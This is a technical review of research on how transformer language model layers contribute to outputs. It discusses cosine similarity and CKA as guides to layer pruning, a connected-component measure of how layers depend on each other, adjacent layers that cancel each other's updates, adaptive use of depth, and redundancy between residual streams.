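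A layer that barely changes the residual stream can still be necessary for the answer, as a stream with two entries shows. Suppose the state is (1, 0), and a layer adds 0.01 to the second entry if the answer is yes and subtracts 0.01 if it is no. The old and new states have a cosine of 0.99995. A later layer then multiplies the second entry by 1,000, which gives 10 or −10 and decides the answer. Without the first layer, the second entry stays at 0 and the later layer has nothing to amplify. The first layer can even have the lowest score of all the layers if the others write large values into entries that the output ignores.

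The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training produces them. To test how closely real models resemble them, Hinostroza and colleagues removed each of the 28 middle layers of Mistral, Pythia and OLMo, one at a time, and measured accuracy on ten datasets. One layer, OLMo's layer 16, came close to the construction. It had a very low cosine score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% and reduced performance on a set of science questions to chance.

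Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the layers by cosine score and by loss of accuracy. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This number sounds worse than it is, because a random ranking of 28 layers would differ in 96.4% of cases. Many layers also cause similar losses, so their exact order is partly noise. The researchers count 53.6% of cases as substantial errors, which is more informative but also needs a chance level for comparison.

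The correlation between cosine score and change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. As expected, layers that turn the state more tend to matter more, but the score explains only 2% to 21% of the variation. The comparison leaves out the first two and last two layers, which were clear outliers and obviously important. Including them would probably strengthen the correlations without helping anyone choose among the middle layers.

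Cosine similarity also doesn't show how much a layer's importance varies between tasks. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but by only 1% on a programming dataset, though the layer's cosine score was similar on both. When Hinostroza and colleagues used measured accuracy instead to choose which layers to prune from Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers. So the immediate decline on reasoning tasks that Gromov and colleagues reported depended partly on which layers they deleted.

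Cosine similarity still works reasonably well for choosing which layers to prune. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after each method removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, using a mixture of data from all eight benchmarks to choose the layers.

| Method for choosing layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0% |
| Measured accuracy | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 60.1% |
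| Estimated change in loss, from gradients | 56.1% |
| Perplexity | 47.1% |

Choosing layers by cosine similarity took about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours by measured accuracy. Cosine similarity was also less sensitive to the data used to choose the layers. Measured accuracy fell to 50.2% when Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers using only general web text.

Fine-tuning after pruning nearly erased the differences between the methods. With a quarter of the layers removed, even random deletion was competitive. With half removed, choosing layers by measured accuracy scored 42.2, choosing them by cosine similarity scored 31.2, and random deletion scored 20.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Cosine similarity therefore gives some information about which layers can be removed.

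The success of random deletion also suggests that the damage from deleting a layer may be a poor measure of the work that layer does. If a little training can repair the damage, much of it may come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. For example, a layer that added the same long vector to every token would do no work specific to the text, but removing it could ruin the model because later layers were trained on inputs containing that vector.

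### The part of an update that depends on earlier layers

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, ask how much of a layer's update exists only because of what earlier layers did. This separates a layer's dependence on earlier layers from the residual connection carrying the state forward.

Take two layers whose updates are f₁(h) and f₂(h). Starting from state h, the first layer gives h + f₁(h). The second layer reads this new state, so the result is

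h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

Without the first layer, the second would have added f₂(h). The part of its update that depends on the first layer is the difference,

U = f₂(h + f₁(h)) − f₂(h)

Suppose the state is the number 2, the first layer adds 1, and the second adds a tenth of the square of its input. The second layer then adds 0.9, but it would add 0.4 without the first layer, so U is 0.5.

One can get the same number from four runs of the model, by taking the result with both layers, subtracting the results with each layer alone, and adding back the original state. In the example, this is 3.9 − 3 − 2.4 + 2, or 0.5. For a larger set of layers T, let F(S) be the state after running only the layers in a subset S, in their usual order. Then

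U(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of layers in S. With three layers, this means taking the result of all three, subtracting the three results for pairs, adding the three results for single layers and subtracting the original state. What remains requires all three layers together. Kim and Lim call it the connected component. Six layers require 64 runs.

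If every layer added a fixed vector regardless of its input, U would be zero for any set of two or more layers, even though the states would be highly similar. The measure therefore removes the effect of addition that confounds cosine similarity and CKA. But it doesn't measure nonlinearity, since U would be W₂W₁h if the layers multiplied their inputs by matrices W₁ and W₂.

Kim and Lim allow for growing updates by dividing the length of U by the length of the update that the last layer writes after all the earlier layers in the set have acted. In the example, this gives 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The result can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the update.

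They applied the measure to groups of two to six consecutive layers, using Wikipedia text and checkpoints from seven models.

| Model | Two layers: start | Two layers: end | Rise | Six layers: start | Six layers: end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 1.76× | 0.02 | 0.98 | 47.1× |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 1.62× | 0.06 | 1.38 | 23.6× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.66× | 0.02 | 1.23 | 60.8× |
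| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.82× | 0.02 | 0.81 | 52.7× |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1.80× | 0.02 | 1.40 | 64.4× |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.05× | 0.07 | 1.08 | 16.5× |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.71× | 0.03 | 0.37 | 14.1× |

The component rose for every model and group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level until about 2 billion tokens of training. The starting values for OLMo and Amber come from their earliest released checkpoints, which were already partly trained, so the rise from initialization could be larger than the table shows. The difference is probably small, because these values are close to those of untrained Pythia models with the same width and number of layers.

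For pairs of layers, the starting value is already about half the final value or more. Even random layers depend on one another, because each reads a stream that the others have changed. For six layers, the value rises 14- to 64-fold, but this is equivalent to a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for each layer after the first, which is close to the rise for pairs.

Longer updates could explain part of the increase. As Kim and Lim acknowledge, the normalization accounts for the size of the last layer's update but not for the sizes of earlier updates. If earlier updates become longer relative to the stream, they change the last layer's input more, so U can grow even if the layer has not become more sensitive.

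The values for six layers also depend on the last layer's response to 32 versions of its input, most of which never occur in normal use. If each response contained an unrelated error of only 17% of the update's length, the errors would add up to a normalized component of about 0.98, the value for Pythia-410M. Erratic responses to missing layers could therefore look like a computation that requires all six. This matters less for pairs, where U compares only two responses.

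### Does the joint component matter?

To test whether the connected component affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer in the group and let the rest of the model run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length there instead. Removing the component raised perplexity more than subtracting the random vector did in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For a group of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the component multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The differences were often small in Amber, where the factors for a group of four layers were 1.1 and 1.04.

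The component is clearly relevant, but a random vector is a weak control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector mostly points in directions that hardly affect later layers, while anything a layer writes is likely to point in directions that do affect them. Subtracting the connected component of a different token would be a stricter control. Where the normalized component exceeds 1, the test also removes a vector longer than the layer's whole update.

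Kim and Lim compared U with CKA for all pairs of layers. The rank correlation was negative in all seven models, from −0.66 to −0.19, so more similar layers tend to depend on each other less. Update length probably accounts for some of this, because a short update changes the state little, which keeps CKA high, and changes a later layer's input little, which keeps U small.

Kim and Lim used the two measures to choose blocks of two to four consecutive layers to remove, and the choices were usually similar. In the Pythia models, removing the block chosen for its high CKA did less damage than removing the one chosen for its weak connected component in 12 of 15 comparisons. In Amber, however, removing the two-layer block with the highest CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the one with the lowest CKA raised it only to 26.9. Choosing by CKA also worked badly there for three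 and four layers. Therefore, using a similarity rule that works in one model family can lead to removing the wrong layers in another.

### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

States can also stay similar because one layer undoes part of the previous layer's update. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layer updates on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern.

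If a layer erased everything the previous layer had added, the states before and after the pair would be identical, and Gromov and colleagues' method would choose the pair for deletion. But the first layer's update might still have mattered, because the second layer's attention at later positions could have read it before it was erased.

If distant updates are slightly aligned, this cancellation is compatible with Aubry and colleagues' finding that trained models take straighter paths than perpendicular updates would produce. In a 32-layer model where all neighbouring updates have a cosine of −0.2, an average cosine of 0.04 between all other pairs is enough to produce the line-shape score of 4.25 that they found.

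Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's update in the second layer's input. As they made the update larger, the second layer opposed it more, almost linearly. When they removed the update, the second layer sometimes wrote in the update's direction, as if replacing it.

They also used the Jacobian of the second layer's update to find which parts of the first update it cancels. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, many of the main directions in the first update had values near −1, meaning that the second layer removes almost exactly what the first wrote there. It amplified a smaller set of directions by about half, so it doesn't simply shrink the whole update. For neighbouring layers that did not oppose each other, the values clustered around 0. They suggest that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes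 the wrong ones, but they don't test this explanation.

The cancellation develops during training. In OLMo-7B, it was not consistently present after 5% of training and began to appear by 21%. The paper concludes that untrained models lack it. The earliest checkpoint the paper describes was already partly trained, but an effect that appears this late is unlikely to come from the architecture alone.

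### Easy and hard questions

A layer that does little on most text could also still matter for difficult questions. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tests this with short stories about families. The model must combine two to ten stated relationships to work out how two people are related, and the answer is always a single word.

In pretrained models, the evidence from the geometry of the updates was inconclusive. Stories with more steps had slightly longer updates in some middle and late layers when the paper averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token, where the model predicts the answer. In several model families, the updates were closer to perpendicular to the residual stream for easier stories, the opposite of the pattern in models fine-tuned on the task.

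Other methods found differences that these measurements did not show. With the logit lens, some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, began to favour the correct answer several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. The paper also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original state at a single layer and token, to find where the model used that information. Models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the story had more steps. A model can therefore use its depth differently for easy and hard stories even when the average updates are similar.

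The results for fine-tuned models are clearer but harder to generalize. Fully fine-tuned models used the most layers for the task, but they lost their general language ability, with perplexity above 1,000 on Wikipedia text. Stories with more steps are also longer, so some of the difference in the updates could come from prompt length. Adding irrelevant sentences to the easier stories would control for length.

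### Similar streams that are not interchangeable

Networks with several residual streams allow a more direct test of whether similar representations can replace each other. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, one of the designs in *DepthBench*. In the model's middle layers, the four streams formed two similar pairs as measured by CKA, 0 with 2 and 1 with 3.

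Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions this reversed. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one reversed 75% to 81% of the change. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 reversed 82%, but restoring stream 1 reversed only 67%. They conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant and that high similarity doesn't make two streams interchangeable.

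Streams 2 and 3 belong to different pairs, but restoring either one reversed almost the same share of the change in predictions (73% and 72%), so streams don't have to be similar to contribute equally. Reversing most of the change also doesn't prove that a stream is redundant. The study measures the change by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the model's output scores. If two streams pushed those scores equally far in the same direction, losing both would cause about four times the divergence of losing one. Restoring either would then reverse about 75% of the change, even if neither could replace the other.

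A rotated copy of a stream would have a CKA of 1 with the original but be useless as a replacement, because the model adds the streams together before passing them to each sublayer. Copying stream 2 into stream 0's place, instead of restoring stream 0's own values, would directly test whether stream 2 can replace stream 0.
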